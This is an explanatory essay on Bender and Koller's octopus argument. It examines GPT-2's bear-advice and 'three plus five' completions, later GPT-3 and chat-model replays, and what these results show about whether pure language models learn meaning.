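# Bender and Koller's bear and arithmetic prompts: GPT-2's answers and later models' answers

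## What did Bender and Koller ask GPT-2 about the bear, and what did it answer?

In 2020 Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, published *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a position paper on what computers can learn from text. By then, programs that learn to predict text were doing well on many standard tests of language, and some researchers and journalists were saying that these programs understood what they read. Bender and Koller argue that a system that learns only from the form of language has no way to learn its meaning.

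Bender and Koller's paper is nearly all argument, but they tried two short prompts on GPT-2, a text-predicting program from OpenAI. One was a plea for help from someone being chased by a bear. The other, in the paper's second appendix, was a sum for the program to finish.

### Form, meaning and an octopus

By *form* Bender and Koller mean whatever anyone can observe of language: marks on a page, sounds, the bytes of a text file. *Meaning*, in their usage, is a relation between a form and something outside language, namely the communicative intent that a speaker uses the form to evoke. They write the relation as a set of pairs,

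M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions in a language and I the set of communicative intents. A pair (e, i) belongs to M if people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. To understand an utterance is to get from e to i. Somebody who hears "it's cold in here" and shuts the window has done so, though the sentence contains nothing about windows. The listener supplied the room, the draught and a guess at what the speaker wanted.

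Bender and Koller define a *language model* as any system trained only to predict strings of text, whether those strings are characters, words or sentences. People now use the term more loosely, so "pure language model" is a safer name for the systems their argument covers. A *chat model* such as ChatGPT starts as a pure language model and is then trained on human demonstrations and ratings to answer requests. GPT-2 never had this further training, so it is a pure language model. Its training data contained many expressions but, by Bender and Koller's definitions, no intents.

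Bender and Koller illustrate the point with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and type messages to each other over an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen either island and starts with no English, but it is very good at statistics. After listening long enough, it can predict with great accuracy how B will respond to whatever A types. Then O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

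The deception works for a while because much small talk is predictable. Even when A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building it, O can get by with congratulations like those B used to send. The reply seems sensible to A because she herself knows what a catapult is and reads meaning into O's words.

An angry bear is chasing A, and she asks O to help her make a weapon out of a couple of sticks. O can no longer get by with stock congratulations. Bender and Koller hold that O must fail here, because a useful answer requires connecting "bear" and "stick" with things O has never come across. They add in passing that it also takes reasoning and creative problem solving, so a failure on this task could come from a lack of those abilities instead.

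### The bare plea and the survivalist

GPT-2 was a natural stand-in for the octopus. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes a model "trained simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given some opening text, GPT-2 assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The software around it draws one of these, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The resulting text is called a *completion*.

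This procedure does not treat questions as things to answer. GPT-2 learned in training to continue a text the way that kind of text tends to continue. A question on a help page is usually followed by an answer, but in a thriller it may be followed by a gunshot or another question.

Bender and Koller ran their first trial on 4 December 2019, using the Allen Institute for AI's online demo of GPT-2, and reported it in the paper's seventh footnote. The prompt was just a plea for help from someone who had a bear behind them and only sticks to hand, and who asked what to do. GPT-2 continued, "You're not going to get away with this!"

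This answer is worthless as advice but passable as the next line of a story. A villain who had set the bear on his victim might shout it, or the victim might shout it at the bear. The bare plea doesn't establish who speaks next, or whether anyone else is there. The first trial is therefore rather weak evidence about what GPT-2 could do with a request, since it is unclear that the prompt presented it with one.

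Bender and Koller seem to have noticed the difficulty, because their second trial addresses it. GPT-2's makers, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI, held that a prompt can cue a task by imitating the kind of text in which the task occurs. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" after an article, since people on the web write this abbreviation of "too long; didn't read" before a short version. To get a translation, they gave the model several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French translation, and then a new English sentence and an equals sign. They didn't retrain the model for either task, but arranged the text so that a good continuation would also be a good answer.

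In the second trial, which fills Appendix A, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear prompt. They did this on 9 December 2019 through Talk to Transformer, a website by the engineer Adam King where anyone could type a prompt into GPT-2. This time they wrote the plea as a scene with two characters, "Robinson", whose name recalls Robinson Crusoe, and a "survivalist". They evidently chose a survivalist because, in most stories where somebody in danger turns to such a person, the survivalist says something about how to survive.

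Bender and Koller printed five random completions of this prompt. The frame partly worked, since the text now began as advice, but it then drifted away from the emergency. In the footnote, Bender and Koller call the results entertaining but no more helpful to A than the first reply.

Drift of this kind was typical of GPT-2. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the claims being made for the model, tried many prompts on the same website for his 2020 essay in The Gradient, *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. He credits GPT-2 with remarkable fluency and a fair ability to keep to a topic and a cast of characters, but observes that it starts to wander over longer passages. In his shorter examples, it loses track within a single sentence. It answered two arithmetic prompts with numbers, as it should have, but both were wrong. It counted five trophies after two were put on a table and another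 was added, and 24 cookies on four plates that held one each.

Something similar probably happened with the word "survivalist". It is associated with the vocabulary and style of survival advice, which GPT-2 could produce. To remain advice for A, the text also had to stay consistent about one person, one bear and a few sticks.

Bender and Koller also tried other characters, including Crocodile Dundee, the Australian bushman of the 1986 film. They remark that the choice of characters made a big difference, and that Robinson and the survivalist gave the best results they saw. In line with their argument, they attribute the poor quality of even these results to GPT-2 not knowing what the words mean.

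The remark about characters fits Bender and Koller's explanation quite well. Somebody who understood that a bear was coming would give much the same advice whatever the name of the person facing it, but GPT-2's output depended heavily on who was in the scene, as one would expect of a system that matches styles of text. However, a model so sensitive to its prompt might also have done better with one that Bender and Koller did not think of. They do not report how many prompts they tried to get "the best results they saw".

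### How much the trials can bear

Appendix A is a very small experiment. Five completions would be a reasonable sample if GPT-2 behaved much the same way every time, but it did not. Marcus reports in The Gradient that its answers "vary wildly" from one trial to the next. In one example, he told the model that a man came from Delphi, in Greece, and a woman from Venice, in Italy, and then had it name the language the man most likely spoke. Given the same prompt each time, it answered Greek, then Latin, then Coptic Arabic. Someone who saw only one run could have formed a very different opinion of GPT-2 depending on which run it was.

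Suppose a strict judge failed all five of the bear completions. A model that gave a usable answer one time in five would still fail all five about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The chance of five failures drops to about 5% only when the true rate of usable answers reaches about 45% (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). The five completions are therefore strong evidence that GPT-2 didn't handle the plea reliably, but little evidence about whether it could occasionally give a usable answer.

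However, there was no strict judge and no rule for judging the answers, and it is unclear what would count as a pass. In the story, A wants a weapon made of sticks. A park ranger might tell her to forget the sticks and back away slowly, which one judge could mark as excellent advice and another as a failure to answer the question.

The drift also makes the completions hard to score. GPT-2 wasn't trained to stop once an answer was complete, so a completion could begin with a usable instruction and continue into nonsense. A judge who read only the first sentence would score it differently from one who read to the end. I suspect most readers of the appendix would agree that the completions don't help A, but judging a handful of texts doesn't give a rate to compare with another model's.

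Nobody put the same plea to people either. The octopus story sets a human standard, since O has to pass for B, and B may know nothing about bears either. Without a sample of human replies, we don't know how many people would come up with a workable weapon at short notice. A poor answer might reflect ignorance of what "bear" means, a prompt that failed to cue the task, or weak reasoning and creative problem solving, which Bender and Koller mention in an aside. The trial has no control that would separate these explanations.

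The appendix also leaves out the sampling settings, so anyone who wanted to repeat the bear trial exactly would have to guess them. These settings control how strongly the software favours the likeliest next words. Favouring them strongly produces safe, often repetitive text, while giving unlikely words more of a chance produces livelier text that goes off topic sooner. OpenAI found that its success in detecting GPT-2's output depended heavily on the sampling method, so the effect on the text is large enough to measure.

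OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Bender and Koller name the version with 774 million parameters, which OpenAI released in August 2019. The full version, with 1.5 billion, came out on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). That was about a month before either trial.

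Bender and Koller may have used the full version without knowing it. Gizmodo reported the week of its release that the full-sized model was available on King's site, and King had earlier told visitors, in a note that Digital Trends quoted, that he would likely run it once OpenAI released it. But on the day of the release, The Next Web was still sending readers to the site to try the 774-million-parameter model. Either the label in the appendix was out of date by 9 December, or the site was still running the smaller model or had gone back to it.

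The model's size probably made little difference. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the next smaller one. OpenAI called the gain from the 774-million version to the full model marginal. Credible text isn't necessarily good advice, but these figures give no reason to expect that the larger model would have helped A.

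Bender and Koller chose the prompt that worked best, which favored GPT-2 over their own thesis, and then printed random completions of it. By contrast, according to Marcus in The Gradient, *The Economist*'s published interview with GPT-2 from the same month left out four less coherent or less funny answers for every one it printed. That kind of selection makes the model look better, and a critic could as easily have made it look worse by showing only the silliest output. Because Bender and Koller did not select the completions in either direction, and chose a favorable prompt, the poor results are more telling than five samples would otherwise be, though the settings and a score are still missing.

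Bender and Koller's argument does not rely on their GPT-2 trials. In the main text, they argue that the octopus must fail because it has learned only from form, and a useful reply to A depends on what lies outside form. A footnote there shows what a large language model of the day might reply, and the appendix follows up on the footnote.

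## How did later models answer the bear prompt?

GPT-3 came out in 2020, the same year as Bender and Koller's paper, and with some help it produced sensible-sounding advice about a bear. A chat model later gave a mixed answer to a disguised version of the question. The accounts of both trials omit much, and neither model was given exactly the request that A makes in the octopus story.

### GPT-3 and a reworked prompt

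Gwern Branwen, a blogger who writes about language models, began experimenting with GPT-3 in June 2020 through OpenAI's test programme. GPT-3 was 116 times the size of the full GPT-2, but it was also a pure language model, so Bender and Koller's argument applies to it.

Branwen gave GPT-3 several of the paper's prompts, apparently starting from the versions in the appendices. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a 2020 essay on the dispute over the paper, reports that GPT-3 could, "with some cajoling", produce reasonable-sounding advice for dealing with a bear.

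Branwen cajoled GPT-3 by rewriting the prompt. His general method was to imagine that a person had already written the text he wanted, work out how its first few sentences would read, and give GPT-3 those sentences to continue. For the bear prompt, according to the essay, he tried to steer the model towards advice on handling wildlife, which almost certainly appeared in its training data. The essay doesn't quote any of the answers or give the number of attempts, so "reasonable-sounding" is Branwen's summary judgement.

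Branwen and the essay draw opposite conclusions from the repeated prompting. Branwen holds that when GPT-3 fails, the user has often asked badly. The essay replies that he "in some sense made B&K's point", because a system that needs such careful prompting would hardly be a helpful conversation partner. A is being chased by a bear and can't keep revising her message until it works.

That is a fair objection to treating GPT-3 as a stand-in for B. It has less force in a comparison with GPT-2, because Bender and Koller had steered GPT-2 too, with their scene and choice of characters. Only GPT-3 seems to have given usable advice with such help. The improvement was probably real, but its size is unknown without a count of the prompts and attempts for each model.

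### How the wording changed

People who discuss "the bear prompt" may have any of several requests in mind.

| Version | Situation | Request | Model that answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octopus story | An angry bear is chasing A, who has a couple of sticks | A way to make a weapon | None (a thought experiment) |
| Footnote 7 | A bear is chasing the speaker, who has only sticks | What to do | GPT-2 |
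| Appendix A | The same plea, in a scene with a survivalist | What to do | GPT-2, and apparently GPT-3 after rewriting |
| New York Magazine, 2023 | An angry bear is attacking A, who has some sticks | Help with defending herself | None (a retelling of the story) |
| Forum variant | A "wayfarble" is attacking, and the speaker has only "deens" | How to defend against it | A chat model |

The magazine's version comes from *You Are Not a Parrot*, a New York Magazine profile of Bender that brought the octopus to a much wider audience. A calls out, "I'm being attacked by an angry bear", asks for help working out how to defend herself, and mentions the sticks last. They are just something she has with her, whereas in the paper's story they are the material for a weapon.

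The profile also gives an example of useful instructions that the octopus can't provide, which is to fetch some coconuts and rope and build a catapult. In the paper, the coconut catapult belongs to an earlier exchange. The profile combines the two scenes, and its example answer doesn't mention the sticks.

The system under discussion also changed. In *Bender's Octopus*, a post to a futurist mailing list, Swobe (2023) copied the magazine's passage and inserted "[ChatGPT]" after the first mention of the octopus. He agreed with Bender and ran no trial. ChatGPT is a chat model, so anyone who read the post and tried the plea on it would have been testing a different kind of system from the one in the paper.

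### Wayfarbles and deens

A user of an online technology forum tried something similar in the thread *We've learned to make "machines that can mindlessly generate text"*. The user found the octopus story puzzling. They had never met a bear either, and knew about bears only from reading and videos. They wrote that before reading about bears or watching the videos, they wouldn't have known what to tell A, though they might have worked something out from the words "attacked" and "defend". So they replaced the familiar nouns and asked how to defend themselves against a wayfarble with only deens on them.

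The thread is undated. The user calls the model only "GPT", but another user takes it to be ChatGPT, which would put the trial no earlier than the end of 2022. The first user describes the prompt without quoting it and mentions one answer, a numbered list of at least six items. They quote two of the items, one because it impressed them and the other because it didn't.

The impressive item was to throw the deens away from oneself to distract the wayfarble and get a chance to escape. The question didn't explain what deens were. The model seems to have treated them as loose objects that a person could throw. That is a reasonable guess about things somebody has "on" them, but it could easily be wrong, since deens might be boots.

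The other item recommended making noise because wayfarbles "are known to be sensitive to certain sounds". No such sensitivity is known. The user called this "bullshittery" but thought no other item stood out that way, and ended up with mixed views on the octopus thought experiment.

The second user was less impressed because the model went along with "wayfarble" when it should have asked what one was. They allowed that the first user might have primed it to play along, which is impossible to tell without the exact prompt. A person who received this message from a friend would surely ask about the wayfarble, but one who took it for a game might answer much as the model did.

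Inventing the nouns was a good idea, because the model's training data can't have included safety advice about wayfarbles. But the rest of the question was ordinary English, and the word "defend" is enough to prompt general advice about attacks. The user mentions staying calm and creating distance as examples of the good advice in the list. Such advice suits nearly any attacker, so it reveals little about whether the model had inferred anything about this one. The item about the deens is better evidence, because the model at least had to assign them some properties.

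Detailed records of chat models answering the original bear prompt are surprisingly hard to find, given how often people retell the story. This includes GPT-4 and the models of 2025 and 2026. A current chat model would very likely give fluent and mostly sensible advice about a bear, but this is a prediction that would need to be tested.

### What counts as a good answer?

Officials in North America usually advise people who meet a bear not to run, and to back away slowly if the bear isn't approaching. If it attacks, they advise fighting back with whatever is at hand against a black bear, but playing dead for a grizzly.

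None of the wordings mentions the bear's species, so the best reply might be to ask what the bear looks like. A judge looking for a weapon would mark that reply as a failure. Even when fighting is the right course, a stick already works as a club, and a person under attack has no time to turn it into anything better.

It helps to score separately whether an answer addresses the danger, whether it uses the sticks, and whether it would be safe to follow. The answer about throwing the deens is the most complete on record from these replays, so suppose a model had given the same answer about a bear and some sticks.

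Throwing the sticks clearly addresses the danger, because it is meant to get the person away from the animal. It also uses the sticks, but only by getting rid of them. That is enough for the prompt in footnote 7, which is only a question about what to do, and probably for the magazine's version, since a distraction is a sort of defence. It fails the task in the octopus story, where A wants a weapon and would be left with no weapon and no sticks.

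Safety is where the advice looks worst. A frightened person who reads about "an opportunity to escape" will probably run, which is what rangers tell people not to do. If the bear ignores the throw, the person has also given up the only thing they could have fought with. A strict judge would fail the answer on this ground alone, while a judge who wanted it to sound reasonable might pass it. (For the wayfarble itself, the criterion can't be applied, as there is no fact about what wayfarbles do when someone throws things.)

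The advice to make noise shows a related difficulty. Shouting and clapping can help drive off a black bear, so the advice would have been reasonable if the animal had been a black bear. But the model made up its reason for the advice, and a judge who scored only the recommended action would miss that.

The profile's catapult is no better. It addresses the danger, but it leaves the sticks unused and requires A to look for coconuts while under attack. The suggestion may show that the adviser knows what coconuts and ropes are for, which is what interests Bender and Koller, but following it could get A killed. Telling A to raise the sticks above her head to look larger and back away slowly would satisfy all three criteria, though it wouldn't give her a weapon.

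### Retries and discarded questions

GPT-3, like GPT-2, could give a poor answer to a prompt and then a good answer to the same prompt, so users could often get a better answer by asking again. The forum post *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* describes how users tend to undo a weak answer and retry, or trim the text where it stops making sense. They also tend to share only the interesting transcripts, and other readers then pass on the most striking of those.

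Suppose a model gives good bear advice one time in 20, and a user tries it 20 times. The chance of at least one good answer is about 64% (1 − 0.95^20). A model that succeeds one time in five has about the same chance, 67%, after only five attempts (1 − 0.8^5). Someone who sees only the good answer can't tell which model produced it, even though the second model succeeds four times as often.

Trimming matters especially for the bear prompt because GPT-2's completions drifted. Any comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-3 needs to use the same rule for where each model's answer ends.

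Branwen defends the search for good answers by arguing that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A bad answer may result from the prompt or the settings rather than a lack of knowledge. A commenter in the same discussion gives the example of *temperature*, a sampling setting. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next word. If those choices lead to a wrong answer, the model will repeat it every time, even if other settings would nearly always produce the right one.

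The second half of the maxim seems right, and it applies equally to GPT-2's five failed completions and to GPT-3's output. The first half holds only if the number of retries is limited. With enough retries, random typing would produce advice about bears, but only the person who recognised it as advice would have any knowledge of the subject. Branwen accounts for this by treating the amount of searching as a measure of quality. For poetry, he estimates that he read 50 to 100 of GPT-2's attempts for each one he selected, but only about five of GPT-3's once he had a good prompt.

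However, a few retries can't account for a good paragraph. Picking the best of 20 answers adds at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of information, slightly less than picking one letter of the alphabet. A coherent paragraph of advice contains far more, so most of it must come from somewhere else. Rewriting the prompt is a more serious concern, because the user can put much of the answer into it. For Branwen's bear trial, the text of the successful prompt therefore matters more than the number of attempts.

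GPT-3's admirers also tried it on Gary Marcus's questions, which GPT-2 had answered badly. Another forum post, *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, reports that GPT-3 did well on every example its author had tried so far, and concludes that Marcus was wrong and the model had some common sense. Branwen had rerun the questions more thoroughly, with the same result. Some of them, such as how many trophies are on a table, have one correct answer, so the reruns are easier to score than answers to the bear prompt, though the same doubts about retries apply.

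Critics were selective too. Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published 157 tests of GPT-3 from August 2020. Douglas Summers-Stay ran the tests because OpenAI had refused Marcus and Davis access. He ran all but nine at two settings, one of them temperature zero, so the results don't depend entirely on the rigid setting that the commenter complained about.

However, Marcus and Davis had designed the questions to be hard, and had first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on some version of GPT-3. They dropped the questions that the game answered reasonably and kept no record of them. They disclosed this and said that the tests were not a representative sample. The 157 tests can still show what kinds of mistake GPT-3 made, but the proportion of wrong answers is a poor measure of how often it went wrong in general.

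Davis describes a later batch from 2022, *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure, but not very drastically". For one story, he left out about ten runs in which GPT-3 had given the right answer.

One participant in the forum discussion followed a better practice, noting every retry and including some of the failures. Another recommended wording the same request in several ways. A tester could do this for the bear prompt in an afternoon by giving one model the paper's wording and the magazine's wording 20 times each and keeping every answer. Somebody who knows about bears could then score the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

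## What became of the claim that no pure language model could add three and five?

In Appendix B of their paper, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and printed five completions, sampled as in the bear appendix. Four gave wrong answers (seven, six, ten and five), and one gave no number. Bender and Koller concluded that the problem was too hard for GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM" (language model), a bolder claim than they made in the bear appendix. By the time they presented the paper in July 2020, OpenAI had described a pure language model that could add two-digit numbers.

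Bender and Koller chose arithmetic because of DROP, a 2019 reading benchmark. Each DROP question comes with a passage, such as a report on a football game, and answering it may require adding, subtracting or counting things in the passage. Bender and Koller say such tasks require interpreting language into an external world, which for DROP is the world of arithmetic. In their terms, the words "three" and "five" are forms and the numbers lie outside language, so a system that learns only from form cannot get from the words to the numbers.

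The prompt tests only a small part of what DROP tests. Answering a DROP question requires finding the right numbers and working out what to do with them, whereas "Three plus five equals" supplies both the numbers and the operation.

### A sum has one right answer

The claim about "any pure LM" is the most directly testable one in either appendix because three plus five has one correct answer, whereas judges can disagree about whether advice would help someone being chased by a bear. The claim also covers every pure language model, including those nobody had built yet, so a single one that can do the sum would refute it. The words "we would argue" mark the claim as an argument rather than a finding, but they don't narrow it.

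A commenter on the forum LessWrong searched *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a later critique of large language models that Bender co-wrote, for claims that evidence could prove wrong. The commenter found hardly any and went back to the 2020 paper. When another participant doubted that Bender and Koller literally held the position the commenter ascribed to them, the commenter quoted Appendix B. The other participant acknowledged missing the passage.

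The bare phrase is not the only way to ask for the sum. Two possible prompts are:

- Three plus five equals
- Q: What is three plus five? A:

The first could begin a line of fiction, perhaps about a character who can't count, so almost anything might follow. The second looks like a quiz or worksheet, where the correct answer nearly always comes next. As with the bear prompt, the version without added context doesn't establish what kind of text GPT-2 is continuing.

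However, the prompt's wording explains less of the failure here than it did for the bear prompt. Four of the five completions supplied a number, so GPT-2 usually continued the phrase as a sum but got the answer wrong.

Random sampling could better explain GPT-2's wrong answers. If GPT-2 gave "eight" a probability of 30% and every other answer less, "eight" would be its most likely answer, but five random draws would all miss it about one time in six (0.7^5 ≈ 0.17). The completions are good evidence that GPT-2 couldn't do the sum reliably. They don't establish that it couldn't do the sum at all, and they are very weak evidence about much larger models that work the same way.

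### GPT-3's scores

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* introduced GPT-3 in May 2020, several weeks before Bender and Koller presented their paper. GPT-3 is a pure language model, and Brown, Mann and colleagues didn't retrain it for any of their tests.

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on addition with 2,000 random problems for each length of number, written as questions such as "Q: What is 48 plus 76? A:". Only exact answers counted as correct. Some prompts contained only the question, and others began with one or 50 solved problems.

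| Numbers to add | No solved examples | One example | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 digits | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Up to 3 digits | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.4% |
| Up to 4 digits | 4.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Up to 5 digits | 0.7% | 3.5% | 9.3% |

A single solved example removed nearly all of GPT-3's errors on two-digit problems. Nobody could learn to add from one example, so GPT-3 must already have been able to do most of those sums, and the example seems to have cued it to do them. Brown and colleagues make a similar point, remarking that recognising the task matters for performing it. Smaller details of format may matter too. MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* record an impression, not a measurement, that GPT-3 did worse when the solved examples used "+" instead of "plus".

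The scores do not include "three plus five" in words, but the two-digit addition test comes close. It drew both numbers from 0 to 99, so about one problem in 100, or roughly 20 of the 2,000, had two single-digit numbers. Given 50 examples, GPT-3 answered all 2,000 correctly, so it would be very surprising if it could not add three and five.

Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, which allow a rough check on Bender and Koller's result. The version with 760 million parameters is about the size of the GPT-2 model that Bender and Koller named, and it evidently couldn't add two-digit numbers. It scored 0.7% on two-digit addition with no examples and 3.5% with 50, while a program that always answered 99, the most common sum, would score about 1%.

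It is harder to tell whether such a model could add single digits. A score of 0.7% means 14 correct answers, and the test would have contained about 20 single-digit sums. The model might have got most of those right and everything else wrong, or it might have been guessing throughout.

Bender and Koller were wrong to extend the result from GPT-2 to every pure language model, but the mistake was understandable. Given no examples, none of the six smallest versions of GPT-3 got more than 3% of two-digit addition problems right, even though the largest of the six had more than 50 times as many parameters as the smallest. The next version, with 13 billion parameters, scored 15.4%, and the full GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored 76.9%. Anyone who had seen only the first six results would have had little reason to expect such an improvement.

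GPT-3 did much worse on DROP itself. The benchmark uses an F1 score from 0 to 100, which gives partial credit to answers that overlap with the correct one. GPT-3 scored 23.6 with no examples and 36.5 with several, while the best system trained specifically for the task scored 89.1. Brown and colleagues point out that leading approaches to DROP combined neural networks with symbolic systems, which manipulate numbers by explicit rules. A claim that GPT-3 would struggle with DROP would have been correct in 2020, but Bender and Koller's claim was about adding three and five.

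GPT-3 is a better counterexample to the claim than the strongest AI systems of late 2026, although it is much worse at mathematics. Those systems were solving research-level mathematics problems, but they had extensive further training and so were not pure language models.

### Recall or calculation?

GPT-3 may simply have memorized that three plus five is eight. There are only 100 sums of two single digits, and its training text must have contained each of them many times. Most adults have memorized these sums too.

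This possibility doesn't help the claim in Appendix B. In Bender and Koller's story, the octopus does well as long as the conversation is predictable, and few English phrases have a more predictable ending than "three plus five equals". A pure language model with a good enough memory should be able to finish it even if everything they say about meaning is true, so their argument didn't require them to claim otherwise.

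Recall is a much less plausible explanation for longer numbers, because there are a million ways to pair two numbers below 1,000. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test, written either with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus". They found 17 (0.8%), and only two for subtraction. Even if GPT-3 had memorised all 17 additions, nearly 1,600 of its correct answers would remain unexplained.

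The search could have missed some sums, since people also write them in columns, in tables and with the numbers in the opposite order. But it would have had to miss an enormous number to explain a score of 80%.

Brown and colleagues also noticed that GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which they took as a sign that it was trying to calculate. A sceptic could reply that a system which had memorised the 100 single-digit sums and applied them to each column separately would also fail to carry.

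Two random digits add up to less than ten 55% of the time, so a system that never carried would get 55% of the two-digit problems right and about 30% of the three-digit ones (0.55² ≈ 0.30). With 50 examples, GPT-3 got 100% and 80%, so it must usually have carried when it needed to. With no examples, it got 34% of the three-digit problems right, which is too close to 30% to show whether it carried. A system that looks up single-digit sums and carries correctly between columns does what children learn to do on paper, and it would be odd to call that mere recall.

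But GPT-3 did not add like a calculator, which is equally good with common and uncommon numbers. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of experiments on language models, reports that their accuracy at arithmetic is highly correlated with how often the numbers involved appear in text. For example, GPT-3 could add 12345678 and 87654321 but was generally poor with large numbers.

Language models have trouble with large numbers partly because they divide text into chunks from a fixed vocabulary, which, according to the survey, splits long numbers in unpredictable ways. A model might receive one number as two chunks and the next as three, so digits with the same place value no longer line up. Poor scores on long sums could therefore reflect this splitting as well as the lack of any method for adding.

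The MIT CSAIL notes describe a related weakness. When the numbers in the problems had commas as separators, prompting GPT-3 with ordinary solved examples failed completely. Examples that wrote out the intermediate steps, known as a scratchpad, worked significantly better, though still not as well as ordinary examples did on numbers without commas. GPT-3's skill seems to have been tied to familiar ways of writing sums, and to have partly transferred to an unfamiliar one when the prompt spelled out the steps.

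Researchers have also looked inside models while they add. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) examines how Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, adds two numbers of up to nine digits each. Each prompt began with two solved sums of the same length as the problem, and the researchers compared the model's internal workings as the numbers got longer. They chose addition because they expected a model good at it to have learned a general rule. They found that Gemma-2-2b had not learned one and worked differently on sums of different lengths.

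Other researchers have used *probes*, simple programs designed to read a piece of information from a model's internal state. Probes recover a number's individual digits accurately but have difficulty recovering its exact value directly. The models' mistakes are consistent with this, since wrong answers tend to differ from the right one by only a digit or so but may be far from it in value. If the right answer is 555, a model is more likely to output 655 than 549.

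The findings on Gemma-2-2b and the probes suggest that "recall or calculation" is too simple a choice, though they don't show exactly what GPT-3 did. A model can process the digits of numbers it has never seen together, which is more than recall, and still lack a single procedure that works for numbers of any length.

For three plus five in particular, an experimenter would have to control what the model reads. *Nothing from Something* (2026) takes this approach to the number zero. It trains small models, some of them the size of GPT-2, on single-digit arithmetic that never includes zero, then tests them on problems that do. Some of the models first learn from filtered or unfiltered web text, to separate what a model picked up about mathematics from the effects of its general reading.

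Someone could test the claim in Appendix B in much the same way, by deleting every statement of three plus five or five plus three from a training set and leaving the other sums in. If the model still answered eight, it could not have memorised the answer.

### Written sums as unit tests

The best defence of Bender and Koller comes from a concession in their own paper. They imagine a model that learns from all the Java code on GitHub but never sees what the programs do when run, and they argue that it could not learn to execute Java. But they acknowledge that real code on GitHub includes *unit tests*, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input. A learner could conceivably pick up the meaning of Java from these input-output pairs. Bender and Koller call this partial grounding, meaning that the learner has something in addition to form.

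A written sum has the same structure as a test of an addition function. A programmer might write the test as `assertEquals(8, add(3, 5))`, which contains the same information as "3 + 5 = 8" in a schoolbook. If the test gives a learner partial grounding in Java, the sum should give it partial grounding in arithmetic. GPT-3's training text contained many written sums, so arguably it did not learn to add from form alone.

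This defence preserves the general principle that nobody could learn arithmetic from text that never pairs a sum with its answer or otherwise reveals what the number words stand for. GPT-3's scores are not evidence against that principle, because its training text included such pairs.

But accepting the defence means giving up the claim about "any pure LM". Bender and Koller define a language model without restricting the strings it learns to predict, so GPT-3 counts as one, and it can add. To save the claim, they would have to call a model "pure" only if its training text contained no worked sums. GPT-2 surely saw some in training, so it would not be pure either, and its five completions would not be evidence about pure models.

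Bender and Koller also qualify the concession by saying that a learner can benefit from unit tests only if its human developer has equipped it to identify and interpret them. Nobody equipped GPT-3 to identify sums, and in training it learned to predict "3 + 5 = 8" like any other string.

GPT-3, a pure language model, learned to add whether or not the condition is right. If the condition is right, GPT-3 learned without any grounding, because written sums gave it none. Otherwise, a pure language model can get partial grounding from text without special help.

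Bender and Koller could instead say that the "problem" in Appendix B was to understand the sum, and that a correct answer doesn't prove understanding. This is coherent, since a wrong answer can show that an ability is missing even if a right answer has several possible explanations. But they describe the prompt as a simple arithmetic problem for GPT-2 to complete, and the only fault they could point to in most completions was a wrong number. Judged by whether the number is right, GPT-3 could do considerably harder sums.

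## Do better answers count against the octopus argument?

According to Quanta Magazine (2025), arguments over whether language models understand anything came to a head with the octopus paper. Both critics and defenders of the models have used answers to the bear prompt as evidence. If GPT-2's bad answers supported the paper, good answers from later models ought to count against it, but that depends on which of the paper's claims a good answer would contradict.

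### The inference and its two ways out

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, don't set out their argument in numbered steps, but for the bear it comes to this:

1. A system trained only on form learns no meaning.
2. Helping A against the bear requires meaning.
3. So a system trained only on form will fail to help A.

If a pure language model does help A, the conclusion is false, and so is at least one of the premises. Either a system can learn some meaning from form alone, or it can help A without learning any, but a good answer doesn't show which.

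A bad answer is even weaker evidence, because a model can fail for reasons unrelated to meaning. In *To Dissect an Octopus*, Julian Michael points out that the octopus's test matches his training, while GPT-2's does not. GPT-2 learned from web text, which is often neither true nor helpful, so a good continuation of it needn't be either. Michael compares GPT-2 with BERT, another text-predicting model, whose top guesses for the blank in "A robin is not a ___" were "robin" and "bird". BERT may have been unable to handle "not", or it may have been guessing likely words when the testers wanted true ones.

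Bender and Koller nevertheless attributed GPT-2's failure to its not knowing what the words mean, so they can't reasonably treat success as irrelevant. Michael asks readers who dismiss good results to be equally sceptical of the bad results in the appendices.

One response is to credit the model with some meaning. Guerzhoy (2024) leans this way in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, treating the claim about arithmetic in Bender and Koller's Appendix B as a prediction that failed. He thinks they did not sufficiently allow for a learner's *inductive biases*, its preferences for some explanations of its data over others. An octopus that favoured simple explanations could compare theories of the world above the sea and settle on the simplest one that accounted for the messages.

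Guerzhoy compares the octopus to an astronomer. Kepler relied heavily on observations that Tycho Brahe had already collected, and nobody could experiment on the planets. But Kepler had seen the sky himself, so he knew what Brahe's tables were about. The comparison therefore supports the idea that a learner can find structure in records more than the idea that it can work out what the records refer to. Guerzhoy's evidence also comes from addition, where structure may be most of what there is to learn, so extending his conclusion to the bear prompt takes a further argument.

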